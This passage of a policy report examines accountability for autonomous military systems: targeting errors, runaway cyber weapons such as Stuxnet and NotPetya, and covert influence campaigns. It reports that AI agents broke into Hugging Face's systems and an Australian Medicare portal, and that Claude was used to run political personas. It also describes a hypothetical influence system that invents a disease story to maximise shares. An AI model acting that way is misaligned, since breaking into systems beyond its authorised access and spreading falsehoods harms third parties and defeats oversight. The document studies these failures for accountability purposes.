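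A review might not have saved the school, because the specialists might have used the same outdated file. But it would have given someone whose job was to look for civilians a chance to notice the football pitch.

Some parts of the system survived, but they do not replace the people who used to examine individual targets. The Pentagon still cited the 2023 instruction in June 2026, and its revised targeting doctrine has new material on reducing civilian harm. Centcom held a symposium on the subject in October.

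The annual casualty reports to Congress are a separate check. A 2017 law required the Pentagon to list operations that had killed or injured civilians, with the date, place and type of each operation and the estimated casualties. The reports made official counts easier to compare with those of outside groups, which have often been much higher. But the law did not require the Pentagon to say whether software had proposed the target, so a report could list every death in a year without revealing any failure of control.

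### Which death tolls officials may cite

On 9 June 2026 the Pentagon restricted what its staff can say about casualties. Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), a memorandum under the Pentagon's new name, implements a law from 2024. It prohibits staff from publicly citing a death toll as authoritative if the number comes from:

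- an organisation that the United States designates as terrorist;
- a government body that such an organisation controls;
- any other source that relies on their figures.

Gaza's health ministry, which Hamas controls, is an obvious example. The memorandum does not mention Minab or Iran, but the United States designates the Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, so the ban would cover a toll from them. It is less clear whether it covers a toll from Iran's judiciary.

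Two other rules may matter more for Minab. Staff may not corroborate unverified figures from anyone and may cite only numbers the department has cleared for release. If no credible information is available, they may not offer an estimate and must say that the department cannot provide an assessment at this time.

The Pentagon's worry is reasonable, since armed groups do inflate death tolls and a general who repeats a false number makes it more believable. The memorandum leaves some room for judgment by defining credible information as what a reasonable person would consider accurate enough for the purpose. It also lets officials mention a prohibited figure to rebut it. Investigators can still use any source internally, because the rules apply only to public communications.

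However, local authorities are often the only people who can count bodies soon after a strike. A department that distrusts their numbers needs staff to produce better ones, and the Pentagon had cut most of those staff before it issued the memorandum. "We cannot provide an assessment" may therefore become the usual answer, and officials could give it even when journalists have already named a strike's victims. The memorandum expires in June 2027, although the department is supposed to incorporate it into a longer-lasting instruction.

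### What exposure changed

In the Kabul case, exposure led to an admission within 19 days, an apology and, eventually, routine target reviews by specialists. But nobody was disciplined, and a new defense secretary reversed much of this change within a few years. The Kunduz hospital attack had earlier led to reviews and mild penalties, but these did not prevent a similar misidentification in Kabul.

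Practice changed somewhat after Minab, without an apology. Palantir gave Maven new tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work, who said the tools had already caught some anomalies. They could prevent another attack based on an outdated label, but they could also strengthen the habit the investigators criticised if analysts assume the software has checked everything. Nothing public suggests that reviewers have more time for each target.

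The new material in the targeting doctrine is weaker evidence of learning, because the Pentagon approved it only weeks after announcing the Minab investigation, and a spokesperson described it as the result of a process that took several years. No force is known to have apologised for using the Kargu-2 in Libya or to have changed how it used the drone.

Reporters had advantages in Kabul that they lacked in Minab. They could visit the courtyard, and the driver's American employer could vouch for him and provide security footage. Iran was under an internet blackout after the Minab strike, but investigators still identified the missile, and by mid-March the Pentagon's own inquiry had blamed the United States. A lack of evidence about who fired therefore does not easily explain the US government's long silence since then.

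### Records that would show a failure of control

The most useful record depends on what went wrong.

| Possible failure | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Out-of-date target | The target file's history, including who last checked it and when |
| Malfunction | The last sensor images, the software's classification of them and the software version |
| Unfamiliar surroundings | Test reports that show where the software worked, for comparison with where the force used it |
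| Enemy interference | Recordings of radio and navigation signals near the target |
| Lost link | The time of the last contact and the last command from the operator |
| Badly framed task | The target types, search area and time limit set before launch |

Outsiders can get few of these. According to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026), the Pentagon has stopped publishing its weapons-testing reports. This makes it harder to tell whether a force used a weapon in conditions where testers had already seen it fail. The Senate's proposed incident repository would help investigators inside the government, but the public might never see it.

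Records matter even if every strike becomes public. In the earlier kinetic example, a failure traced to the force had a 30% chance of leading to a sanction. Suppose investigators have a 50% chance of proving that control failed, and proof leads to a penalty 60% of the time. If missing records cut the chance of proof to 10%, the chance of a sanction falls to 6%. The left side of the rule then drops from 0.68 to about 0.38, and the force no longer keeps the human check. It would keep the check only if investigators could prove the failure at least 26% of the time.

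A drone that destroys itself in an attack can send back its images and classifications before impact only if its radio link still works, so the attacks with the least human supervision also tend to leave the fewest records. The force can at least save the drone's settings before launch, including its mode, permitted targets, search area and software version. Giving a copy to an inspector outside the unit would make it harder to change the file after a strike goes wrong.

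## Cyber operations: effects spread and authors can deny them

Unlike a missile, a hostile program can spread to computers that its developers have never heard of. It leaves no fragments with part numbers, and the state that launched it can usually deny having done so. The force that launched it may also be unable to recall it once it starts to do harm.

### Why code is hard to recall

A military cyber unit might release a program to disable the computers in an enemy's air-defence network. If the program copies itself, deleting one copy leaves the rest, and the unit may not know how many there are. A program that started on one computer and tripled its number of copies every hour would occupy 243 computers after five hours and about 59,000 after ten, so a short delay in noticing a mistake can make it much larger.

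The unit can test the program on a replica of the enemy's network, but it has never seen the real one. The air-defence computers might share a server with a hospital. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, writes that attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations, which is one reason the operations have rarely had broad or lasting strategic results.

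To stop the program, the unit has to get a message to it. Many of the most valuable targets have no internet connection, and defenders who notice an intrusion usually cut the connections they can find. Even when a link works, a program that keeps checking for orders creates traffic that someone may spot. A unit that wants to stay hidden therefore has a reason to do without an off switch.

The alternative is to set limits in advance, like the timer and search area on a drone. Developers can give the program an expiry date and make it check that it has reached the right kind of machine before it does any damage.

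### Stuxnet and NotPetya

In June 2010, security researchers found a program they named Stuxnet. It was designed to wreck centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's plant in Natanz, and it probably destroyed about 1,000 of them. Because the plant was cut off from the internet, Stuxnet had to work there without an operator. Its designers limited it in two ways. It did damage only where it found a particular arrangement of industrial equipment, and it stopped spreading after a set date in June 2012.

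By the end of September 2010, the security firm Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet. About 60% were in Iran, and the rest were in more than 150 countries. The American oil company Chevron later said that it had found the program on its own network. Stuxnet's developers lost control of where it spread, but there are no confirmed reports of physical damage outside Natanz, so the program's check on its target seems to have worked.

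Even that may overstate their loss of control. The New York Times reported in 2012, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet and that a programming error had let it escape from the plant. But Symantec traced the infections to five organisations in Iran, which suggests that the authors released it outside the plant and relied on it to spread into the plant. Researchers have had the code for 16 years and still cannot say for certain how much of the spread was accidental.

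NotPetya did far more damage. It appeared in Ukraine on 27 June 2017, spread abroad within hours and made computers unusable. It displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data. Its victims included the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, a FedEx subsidiary, hospitals in Pennsylvania and the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Maersk had to reinstall the software on about 45,000 computers and put its losses at up to $300 million. A White House assessment, which a former official confirmed to Wired magazine, put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

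Western governments concluded that Russian military intelligence was responsible. It is less clear whether its officers lost control. They may have wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine, or not cared who else they hit. The infection at Rosneft fits indifference or a mistake better than a plan, but only a mistake would count as a loss of control.

### From attack to accusation

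| Attack | Effects beyond the apparent target | Time until governments formally blamed a state | Public consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, found in June 2010 | Infections in more than 150 countries, with little known damage | Iran accused the United States and Israel within a year, but neither has acknowledged it | None |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Companies and hospitals in many countries | 233 days for Britain and the United States | Sanctions, and charges against six officers |
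| Viasat, February 2022 | Internet users across Europe and 5,800 German wind turbines | 75 days | No new penalties with the announcement |

Viasat is an American company whose satellite network provided internet access to Ukraine's armed forces, among others. About an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion, an attack disabled tens of thousands of its customers' modems. The attack also left a wind turbine operator unable to monitor its turbines remotely, though they kept turning. The European Union, Britain and the United States blamed Russia on 10 May 2022, taking about a third as long as they had to attribute NotPetya.

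Better investigation explains only part of this difference. The invasion made the motive obvious, and Western governments had little left to lose in their relations with Russia. Ukraine had blamed Russia for NotPetya within a week, and the CIA reached the same conclusion by November 2017, according to The Washington Post, three months before the American government said so in public. A government may delay because it needs allies to join the statement, or because publishing the evidence would show the attackers how it had watched them.

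In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and several other attacks. In 2022 the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about them. None is publicly known to have been arrested, and Russia's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, but the officers cannot safely travel to many countries. The charges relied partly on harm to American victims, including the hospitals in Pennsylvania, so NotPetya's spread strengthened the case. The prosecution gives other officers a reason to contain their code as well as to hide their identities, although neither reason is strong for someone who never plans to leave Russia.

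### What the American rules ask

Directive 3000.09 would not require senior Pentagon officials to review a program like Stuxnet, because its scope clause excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already had a similar exclusion. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official when the department reissued the directive, said that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to add a cyber requirement (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA either.

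The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* allows the defense secretary to conduct cyber operations "when appropriately authorized", including secret ones against countries the United States is not fighting. It doesn't set out the approval process, which presidents have defined in classified orders. President Obama's 2012 order, which later leaked, required the president's approval for operations likely to have serious consequences, such as deaths or major damage. President Trump replaced it in 2018 with an order that reportedly lets the defense secretary approve more operations without consulting other departments, and Congress had to pass a law before its members could read the new order.

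The next check comes after the operation, when the U.S. Code requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours of any "sensitive military cyber operation". An operation is sensitive if it targets a terrorist organisation or a foreign country with which the United States is not openly at war, and either carries at least a medium risk of unintended ("collateral") effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection, or involves a significant gain or loss of intelligence. The secretary can also designate other operations as sensitive.

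Suppose US Cyber Command, which runs the military's cyber operations, puts a program into a rival's naval network in peacetime. Its planners rate all the risks as low, but the program spreads and shuts down a port in Greece. The Pentagon would then have to tell Congress, because the law also covers operations that turn out to have medium or high collateral effects. But Cyber Command can only report what it knows, and if it has lost contact with the program, it may first hear about the port on the news. The Pentagon also decides for itself how serious the effects were.

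The duty does not apply to operations against an enemy in a publicly acknowledged war. A neighbouring section of the law partly fills this gap by requiring notice within 48 hours when the military uses an approved cyber weapon, and a quarterly summary of the legal reviews of such weapons. The public does not see these notices, but a commander who expects to explain an accident to a hostile committee still has some reason to prevent one.

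A separate law governs *covert action*, an attempt to influence events abroad while hiding the American role. The president must approve a covert action in writing and normally inform the intelligence committees before it begins. But Congress has classified secret military cyber operations as "traditional military activity", which is exempt from this law. The same intrusion may therefore need the president's signature if the CIA carries it out, but only the defense secretary's if Cyber Command does. Congress would normally hear about the CIA operation beforehand. It would hear about the military one within 48 hours afterward if it was sensitive, or otherwise at a quarterly briefing.

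None of these published rules requires that a person be able to stop a running program, although the classified ones may. The White House memorandum of June 2026 comes closer by requiring national security agencies to use controllable AI. An AI agent that had lost contact inside an enemy's network would be unlikely to meet that standard, but the standard would not cover a self-copying program without AI, such as NotPetya. The memorandum doesn't order the Pentagon to end the directive's cyber exclusion, and it leaves "sensitive national security issues" to a classified annex.

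In August 2026 President Trump also authorised private companies to attack foreign criminal networks under government direction. Help Net Security's *White House authorizes private US companies to hack foreign criminal networks* (2026) describes stricter rules than the published ones for the armed forces. Officials must approve each operation in writing and cannot approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A company that accidentally targets an American, or a computer in the United States, must stop and report it immediately. The article mentions no such duty for accidental targets in other countries, such as a hospital in Portugal. Companies also put up at least $1 million, which they lose if they break their contract. That penalty falls directly on the deployer, but it is tiny compared with the damage from NotPetya. Coker's *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation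 in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) reports warnings about escalation and attribution. A foreign government might well mistake a company's error for a deliberate American attack.

### Is it an attack, and is it even unlawful?

The main rules that protect civilians in war apply to "attacks", which Additional Protocol I defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Governments broadly agree that a program that blows up a power station is an attack, but they disagree about one that only stops computers from working.

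France said in 2019 that a cyber operation is an attack if the targeted equipment no longer does its job and the victim has to act to restore it. In 2020 a senior Israeli legal official took the narrower view that an operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage or injury. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential but unofficial guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that its experts were divided, though most would count a loss of function if someone had to replace physical parts.

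Maersk's 45,000 computers worked again after the company reinstalled their software. France would consider disabling them in an armed conflict an attack, but Israel probably would not. Under Israel's narrower view, a planner has fewer legal duties to find out which civilian companies share a network with the target. The planner would arguably still have a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, but a breach would be harder to prove.

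A state is responsible for a peacetime cyber intrusion only if the intrusion breaches an international obligation, and governments disagree about when an intrusion violates sovereignty and whether that is a breach. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that international law had no specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the ban on coercive interference in another state's affairs. The African Union declared in 2024 that any unauthorised access by a state to computer systems on another state's territory is unlawful. Several other governments fall between these positions and consider how much harm the intrusion did.

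The state behind Stuxnet may have broken the law every time a copy reached a new country under the African Union's view, but under Britain's view it may have broken no rule with the copies that did nothing. The British view clearly suits states that regularly enter foreign networks to spy or to watch for attacks. There is also a practical argument for it, because almost every large state spies this way and a prohibition may do little to restrain them.

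### Caution that survives secrecy

A force that expects no penalty may still worry about losing its tools. Once defenders find a program, they can study it, block it and look for similar ones elsewhere. Each extra infected computer makes discovery more likely. Suppose the chance that someone notices the program is one in 1,000 for each computer. With ten infected computers, the force has a 1% chance of exposure. With 1,000, the chance is about 63%. Limiting the spread is therefore in the force's own interest, even if it doesn't care about the owners of the other computers.

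Exposure can also let an enemy use a state's hacking tools. In April 2017 an unidentified group published a set of tools that most experts believe came from the National Security Agency, America's electronic spy agency. The NotPetya attackers used one of them within three months, and American companies were among the victims.

States can retaliate without proof that would satisfy a court. Iran suspected who had built Stuxnet without an American confession. Iranian hackers attacked American banks in the following years, and many analysts saw this partly as revenge. Harming allies could be just as damaging. If an American program shut down a port in Greece, and the Greek government privately learned who was responsible, it might share less intelligence or stop hosting American equipment.

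In the earlier cyber example, the force's own loss from a failure was 20 units, and it dropped the human check. If these dangers raised that loss above about 31, the force would keep the check. Above about 33, it would keep the check even with no prospect of an outside penalty. In cyber operations, where courts and voters cannot make the force keep the check, its own interest could therefore be the main reason it does.

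That interest is strong for a spy program that has to stay hidden for years, but much weaker for a destructive attack on the first day of a war, because the attacker has little further use for the tool once the victim knows about it. Whoever attacked Viasat's network, for example, could not have expected tens of thousands of disabled modems to go unnoticed. The interest is also weaker for a state with few allies, because it has fewer to lose by accident.

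Secrecy can also make the harm worse. The people who wrote a runaway program may be the best able to explain how to stop it, but warning the victims could reveal their role. Classification also limits how much other units can learn from the mistake. Defenders of secrecy reply that openness would expose methods and get people killed, and that officials and legislators with the right clearances can still ask hard questions. They can, but they have to get most of their evidence from the department they are questioning.

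Making cyber operations too difficult to approve could also increase harm to civilians, if it led a government to use missiles instead. Stuxnet damaged a nuclear plant without killing anyone, as far as is known, whereas bombing the plant would have put its workers at risk.

### Agents on military networks

American policy currently favours more offensive operations. *Trump Cyber Strategy Outlines Offensive Posture, Federal Network Security Push* (Smith, 2026) describes a White House plan to use the full range of cyber operations to disrupt hostile networks. *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials had previewed their own strategy, which emphasises offence and AI.

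Sulmeyer expects AI agents to increase the strategic potential of cyber operations mainly by easing the shortage of experts. That shortage has also limited how many mistakes a force could make. If agents let a unit run ten times as many operations without getting better at predicting their effects, the unit should expect about ten times as many accidents.

The US Army is building what one general calls an "agent workforce" to run, defend and attack networks, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). For now, all of its work has a human in the loop. Staff watch how the agents perform, retrain them and gradually decide what they may do alone. This is a sensible way to extend trust on the Army's own network, where staff can see what went wrong and the Army bears most of the damage. A good record there is much weaker evidence of how an agent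 will behave on an enemy's network, where nobody has tested it.

Speed is also a better argument for autonomy in defence, where an intruder may do serious damage while an analyst is still reading the alert. The Army plans to buy agents that detect intruders and act against them automatically. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (2026) quotes an Army official who worried that the agents could themselves be vulnerable: "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed". That risk is a reason for care even if no journalist or court gets involved. MeriTalk reports that Brandon Pugh, the Army's chief adviser on cyber matters, argued at an Association of the United States Army conference in October that fears should not stop the Army from embracing the technology, because hostile actors might use it to do harm whatever the rules are.

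### The 2026 break-ins by AI companies' agents

Two civilian incidents in 2026 give some idea of how quickly people notice and report an agent that has entered someone else's system. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents, which it had been testing, were probably responsible. In August OpenAI and two outside research groups published reports on the breach.

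News of the other case took far longer to reach the people affected. In June an AI company's agent gained access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not receive a report until September. The dates alone do not show how much of the delay came from failing to notice the access and how much from failing to report it.

These two cases suggest that the deployer's cooperation matters a great deal. OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to recognise its own agents, even though it could read their records. Governments took more than seven months to blame Russia for NotPetya, and Russia still denies responsibility. But these are only two cases, and they can't include incidents that nobody noticed or disclosed.

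An army would have less reason to cooperate than Hugging Face or OpenAI. Hugging Face has customers who need to know whether their data is safe, and OpenAI faces regulators, business partners and possible lawsuits. A military unit that finds its agent in a foreign health system faces few of these pressures, and its members might commit a crime by telling the victim. The unit could also hope that the victim would blame criminals.

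A force could still warn victims without admitting responsibility. Intelligence agencies already tell software companies about some of the flaws they discover, without always explaining how they found them. A government could require its cyber units to report any runaway program to an inspector outside their chain of command, who could pass a warning and a fix to the victims through a civilian cyber-security agency. Some victims would guess where the warning came from, so the unit would have to accept a somewhat higher risk of exposure to limit the damage.

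## Information operations: harm is diffuse and rarely traced

In information operations, accountability often fails at the first step, which is noticing the harm. Someone who believes a false claim from a fake account may never learn that it was false or that a foreign military was behind it. By contrast, the companies that NotPetya hit knew at once that something was wrong, because their computers stopped working.

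### How software could run a campaign

Suppose a navy wants people in a foreign port city to oppose a rival's plan for a base there. An autonomous influence system could do most of the work:

1. It collects public posts and sorts the city's residents into audiences, such as dock workers worried about jobs and parents worried about pollution.
2. It writes messages for each audience in the local language.
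3. It runs the fake accounts that post the messages, and replies when real people argue.
4. It measures which messages people share and writes more like them.

Officers would set the goal and perhaps a list of forbidden topics. A more cautious navy would have someone approve each message. If 100 accounts each post 20 times a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds per post, reviewing takes about 17 hours a day, which three people could cover in eight-hour shifts. With 10,000 accounts, it would take more than 200 people. Removing the reviewers would therefore mainly let the navy run more accounts. Speed matters less than in air defence, because a post about a naval base is unlikely to cause deaths by appearing an hour late.

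The navy could lose control at the fourth step. If the system's goal is to get as many shares as possible, it may learn that invented stories are shared most and post one claiming that the rival's sailors have brought tuberculosis to the port. The system would be pursuing the goal it was given, even though nobody had approved the claim.

The messages could also reach citizens of the navy's own country. A dock worker's cousin abroad might share a post, and a newspaper in the navy's home country might quote it. Deleting the original post would not remove the copies, and a public correction would reveal the campaign.

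A campaign can also outlast its purpose. The two governments might settle their dispute over the base, but the accounts could keep attacking the rival because a contractor is still running them or nobody set an end date. Shutting down accounts is easier than recalling a self-copying program, but only if the navy has a complete list of the accounts.

### The accounts exposed in 2022

The two best-documented American campaigns show what happens to a deployer once outsiders notice its campaign. People ran both, so the cases are not evidence of how an autonomous system would behave.

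In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, removed two overlapping sets of accounts for deceptive behaviour. They gave some of the data to Graphika, a firm that analyses online networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory. *Unheard Voice* (2022), the two organisations' joint report, describes a series of covert campaigns aimed at the Middle East and Central Asia over almost five years. The campaigns promoted the interests of the United States and its allies and criticised Russia, China and Iran.

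Twitter's data covered about 300,000 tweets from 146 accounts, and Meta's covered 39 Facebook profiles, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Some of the Twitter accounts belonged to an open American government programme, and the researchers separated these from the covert accounts by examining posts, profiles and technical data. They mapped the covert accounts' Twitter followers to see which audiences the accounts had reached.

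Some groups of accounts posted almost exclusively in the first second of a minute, and some posted at intervals of roughly 15 or 30 minutes. This timing suggests scheduling software or close coordination, but it is not evidence that software chose the messages.

Few people paid attention to the posts. The average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets, and only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The two most-followed accounts in Twitter's data declared a connection to the US military. Two Facebook videos received hundreds of thousands of views, but one was a non-political clip about an Uzbek farmer growing fruit in the desert.

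Meta confirmed to the news site The Record that the network originated in the United States. Twitter listed the United States and Britain as "presumptive countries of origin". When the researchers published their findings in August 2022, neither company had publicly named an organisation or shared the technical details of its investigation, so the researchers had to rely on public clues, such as an account that posed as an individual in Iraq but had earlier claimed to operate on behalf of the US military. In November 2022 Meta said it had found links to individuals associated with the US military.

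The Pentagon began reviewing its clandestine influence work in late 2021, after complaints from Facebook, and the researchers' findings intensified the review. The Washington Post reported on it in September 2022. The review had also uncovered a much more harmful campaign, which the public did not learn about until June 2024.

### The campaign against Chinese vaccines

Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* reports that the US military used fake accounts to discredit Chinese medical aid. In the Philippines, the accounts impersonated local people and attacked Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine. In Central Asia and the Middle East, they told Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin and could be forbidden under Islamic law. Sinovac said its vaccine contained no pork products.

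The campaign began in the spring of 2020. Chinese officials had claimed without evidence that an American service member might have brought the virus to Wuhan, and China was gaining influence by offering medical aid. General Jonathan Braga, who commanded US special operations forces in the Pacific, pressed his superiors in Washington to respond. At least six senior State Department officials objected that a health crisis was the wrong time to spread fear.

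Their opposition might have stopped the campaign in earlier years, when the military needed the embassy's approval for such operations in peacetime. But in 2019 Defense Secretary Mark Esper had signed a secret order that let commanders bypass the State Department when targeting China or Russia. The public record does not show who gave final approval for the vaccine messages. A senior officer involved told Reuters, "We weren't looking at this from a public health perspective."

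Facebook's staff easily identified the accounts and warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020. The Pentagon promised to stop spreading Covid-related propaganda, but the campaign continued. After President Biden took office, Facebook executives complained to his National Security Council, which ordered the military to stop all anti-vaccine messages by spring 2021. Although people, not autonomous systems, ran the campaign, some of these posts continued through April, and other deceptive messages about Covid continued into the summer.

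Nobody knows how many people the campaign harmed. The accounts had tens of thousands of followers in total, and Reuters could not establish how many people saw the posts or whether anyone died after refusing a vaccine because of them. Only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated by June 2021, but an earlier controversy over a dengue vaccine had already made many Filipinos suspicious of vaccines.

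The Pentagon later rescinded parts of Esper's order. Commanders must now work closely with American diplomats in the country concerned, and the rules restrict messages aimed at a whole population. After Reuters published its investigation, the Pentagon acknowledged to the Philippine government that it had made missteps.

No officer or official is publicly known to have been punished. Braga became head of the Army's special operations command in August 2021, before the review began. General Dynamics IT, the main contractor, won a $493 million contract in February 2024 to continue providing clandestine influence services. The Pentagon's audit had criticised the company for failing to hide the origin of the accounts properly. It also found that military leaders had too little control over their contractors. A contractor could respond to the criticism of its concealment by hiding its accounts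 better, which would make the next campaign harder to trace.

In the vaccine campaign, outsiders eventually noticed the accounts and traced them to the military, so the first two links of the accountability chain held, but the third, the penalty, did not. In the earlier information example, the force expected a penalty of only 0.45 units after a failure, and it would keep the human check only if it expected more than about 28. To reach that level, even if outsiders noticed and traced every failure, more than a quarter of failures would have to lead to the full penalty of 100.

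Human approval of each post would probably not have stopped these messages, because senior officers wanted them sent. The diplomats and Facebook's staff were a more useful check because they did not share the military's goal.

### What states are doing with AI

Much of the recent alarm about AI propaganda concerns GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded by the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences. A disgruntled employee appears to have leaked 399 pages of its internal documents. Goldstein and Benson published them in *The GoLaxy Documents*, through Vanderbilt University, so others could examine the evidence.

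The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects millions of posts, profiles individual users and writes messages for them. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* says the system is meant to give each fake account a realistic identity that adapts as it talks to its target. This would cover every step of the navy's campaign, from choosing an audience to adjusting the message. But a company that wants government contracts has a reason to exaggerate. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) and Ohlberg's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) give reasons to separate what GoLaxy says it can do from what it has done.

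| GoLaxy's claim | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| Its system can target people in real time and counter opposing views quickly | The documents do not show whether the system automatically wrote or spread propaganda in any campaign |
| Its fake personas can pass as real people | Researchers found that the accounts in its files were at an early stage and did not yet appear to run sophisticated campaigns |
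| It has already produced "certain political effects" | Experts disagree about its effect on Taiwan's 2024 election, and its defence of China's Covid policy seems to have made little difference |
| It has profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress | The profiles' level of detail is unclear, and American officials saw no evidence that it ran campaigns in the United States |

GoLaxy denies building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and says it is independent of the government. After The New York Times contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. According to the documents, it identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts in connection with Hong Kong's 2020 national security law, then spread messages that played down opposition to the law. It also reportedly used fake Facebook accounts to promote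 Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policy. Most of the dated documents are from 2020, 2022 or 2023, so they are a poor guide to what the company can do with newer models.

Ohlberg finds that most Chinese systems for information operations are still semi-automated. Software assigns tasks to human commentators, supplies talking points and tracks their work, while fully autonomous systems seem to be largely in testing. Language models could change this fastest in operations aimed at foreign audiences, because Chinese agencies are short of people who write foreign languages well. Many of the companies that sell these systems list military or security bodies as clients, but little is known about what those clients buy.

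Accountability may even encourage automation in China. Ohlberg explains that government bodies buy systems to monitor and steer online discussion because officials' careers suffer when public criticism gets out of control. An official who is punished for missing criticism, but not for spreading a falsehood abroad, has good reason to buy a system that reacts quickly but little incentive to check what it writes.

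Researchers also have direct evidence of AI use in propaganda aimed at Taiwan. *China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles. The post still contained a line from an AI prompt, which asked for a version for Taiwanese readers of no more than 500 words. Someone deleted the line within two minutes, but researchers found it in the editing history. The line is evidence that AI helped produce the article, but not that AI ran the campaign or that the military ordered it.

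AI developers have found clearer examples in their own records. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that a commercial operation had used its model Claude to run about 100 political personas for several clients. Claude wrote their comments and also decided whether each account should like, share or ignore a post, which is much closer to autonomy than writing text on request. Anthropic thought the activity resembled state campaigns but could not confirm that a state was behind it. None of the content went viral. OpenAI's threat reports describe campaigns linked to China, Russia and Iran that used its models to write posts and comments. Most of these campaigns drew little response from real people.

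US Special Operations Command has also sought teams of AI agents to increase the scale of influence operations abroad, according to a wish list The Intercept published in 2025. The list doesn't show that the command bought such a system, and there is no public evidence that it has used one.

### What the law requires

In section 1631 of the defence act for fiscal 2020, included in the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*, Congress affirmed that the defence secretary can conduct clandestine information operations, including outside areas of active fighting. Congress exempted these operations, like cyber operations, from the stricter rules for covert action, but it requires the Pentagon in return to brief the defence committees every quarter on significant operations, including all clandestine ones.

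Section 1631 became law in December 2019, a few months before the vaccine campaign began, so the committees should have received briefings that covered the campaign. It is not publicly known what the Pentagon told them. A briefing could describe an operation to "counter Chinese influence in Southeast Asia" without mentioning vaccines, and legislators would have to know enough to ask about them.

Congress has since required more detail. Under a 2022 law in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the Pentagon must notify the committees within 48 hours after it carries out a new influence plan approved by a regional or functional commander, or changes the scope of an existing one. The notice must describe the goals, audience, methods, cost and expected duration. The committees can use the expected duration to decide when to ask whether a campaign has ended.

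The notice is less useful if the system changes the campaign. The navy could accurately report a plan to discuss jobs and pollution, and a week later the system could start inventing stories about tuberculosis. The navy might miss this, or might not consider a new message a change in scope. Congress could require a notice whenever a system spreads claims on an unapproved topic, but the navy would still need to monitor what the system writes.

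Another law requires the defense secretary to inform the American ambassador to a country before authorising an information operation there (U.S. Code's *Notifications relating to military operations in the information environment*). This gives diplomats a chance to object earlier, but not a veto. In 2020 the diplomats objected before the campaign started, and it went ahead anyway.

The military has a reasonable argument against requiring ambassadors to approve information operations. Former officials told Reuters that the old requirement for embassy approval had often prevented commanders from responding quickly to Chinese messages. A false story can spread widely in a day, and an ambassador may care more about good relations with the host government than about a military threat. Giving the ambassador a few hours to decide would address the delay but not the difference in priorities.

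#### Messages that reach Americans

The 2022 law also prohibits the Pentagon from paying for clandestine influence operations "designed to influence" American politics, policies or opinions. A campaign designed for Filipinos that reaches Americans by accident would probably not break this rule. Section 1631 separately makes a senior adviser responsible for a "rigorous" process to limit Americans' exposure to material meant for foreigners.

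An autonomous system could make this harder, because it may choose its audience by how people behave. Software that looks for English-speaking users who discuss Philippine politics will find many Filipino Americans. The Pentagon could exclude accounts that appear to be American, but people often don't state where they live, and users elsewhere can repost the material to Americans.

#### Persuasion in war

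The law of armed conflict does little to restrict persuasion. Its main protections for civilians apply to attacks, and posting false information is not an attack. Additional Protocol I lists misinformation among the tricks that armies may lawfully use, but it prohibits threats of violence whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. States also may not encourage war crimes. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had encouraged acts contrary to humanitarian law by giving Nicaraguan rebels a manual on psychological operations.

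None of these rules clearly covers a lie about a vaccine. In a war, lawyers could argue that such a lie violates the duty to respect and protect medical services. But the United States was not at war with the Philippines, so the law of armed conflict did not apply. The peacetime ban on interfering in another state's affairs generally covers only coercive interference, and it is hard to show that a deceptive post coerced anyone.

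Directive 3000.09 does not cover influence systems, because they are not weapons as it defines them. NSPM-11's requirement that national security agencies use controllable AI should apply to them, but outsiders have little way to check whether a clandestine system meets it.

### Who finds these campaigns

Platforms have the best evidence of who runs fake accounts. In an internal investigation, X (formerly Twitter) used IP addresses and browser data to link more than 150 fake accounts to US Central Command and its contractors in Tampa, Florida. Outside researchers cannot see such data, so they look for repeated phrases, suspicious timing and computer-generated faces, and study who follows whom.

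AI weakens some of these clues. A language model can word the same idea in many ways, and software can post at irregular times. A shared internet connection is harder to hide, so researchers may come to depend even more on platforms, which hold the connection data.

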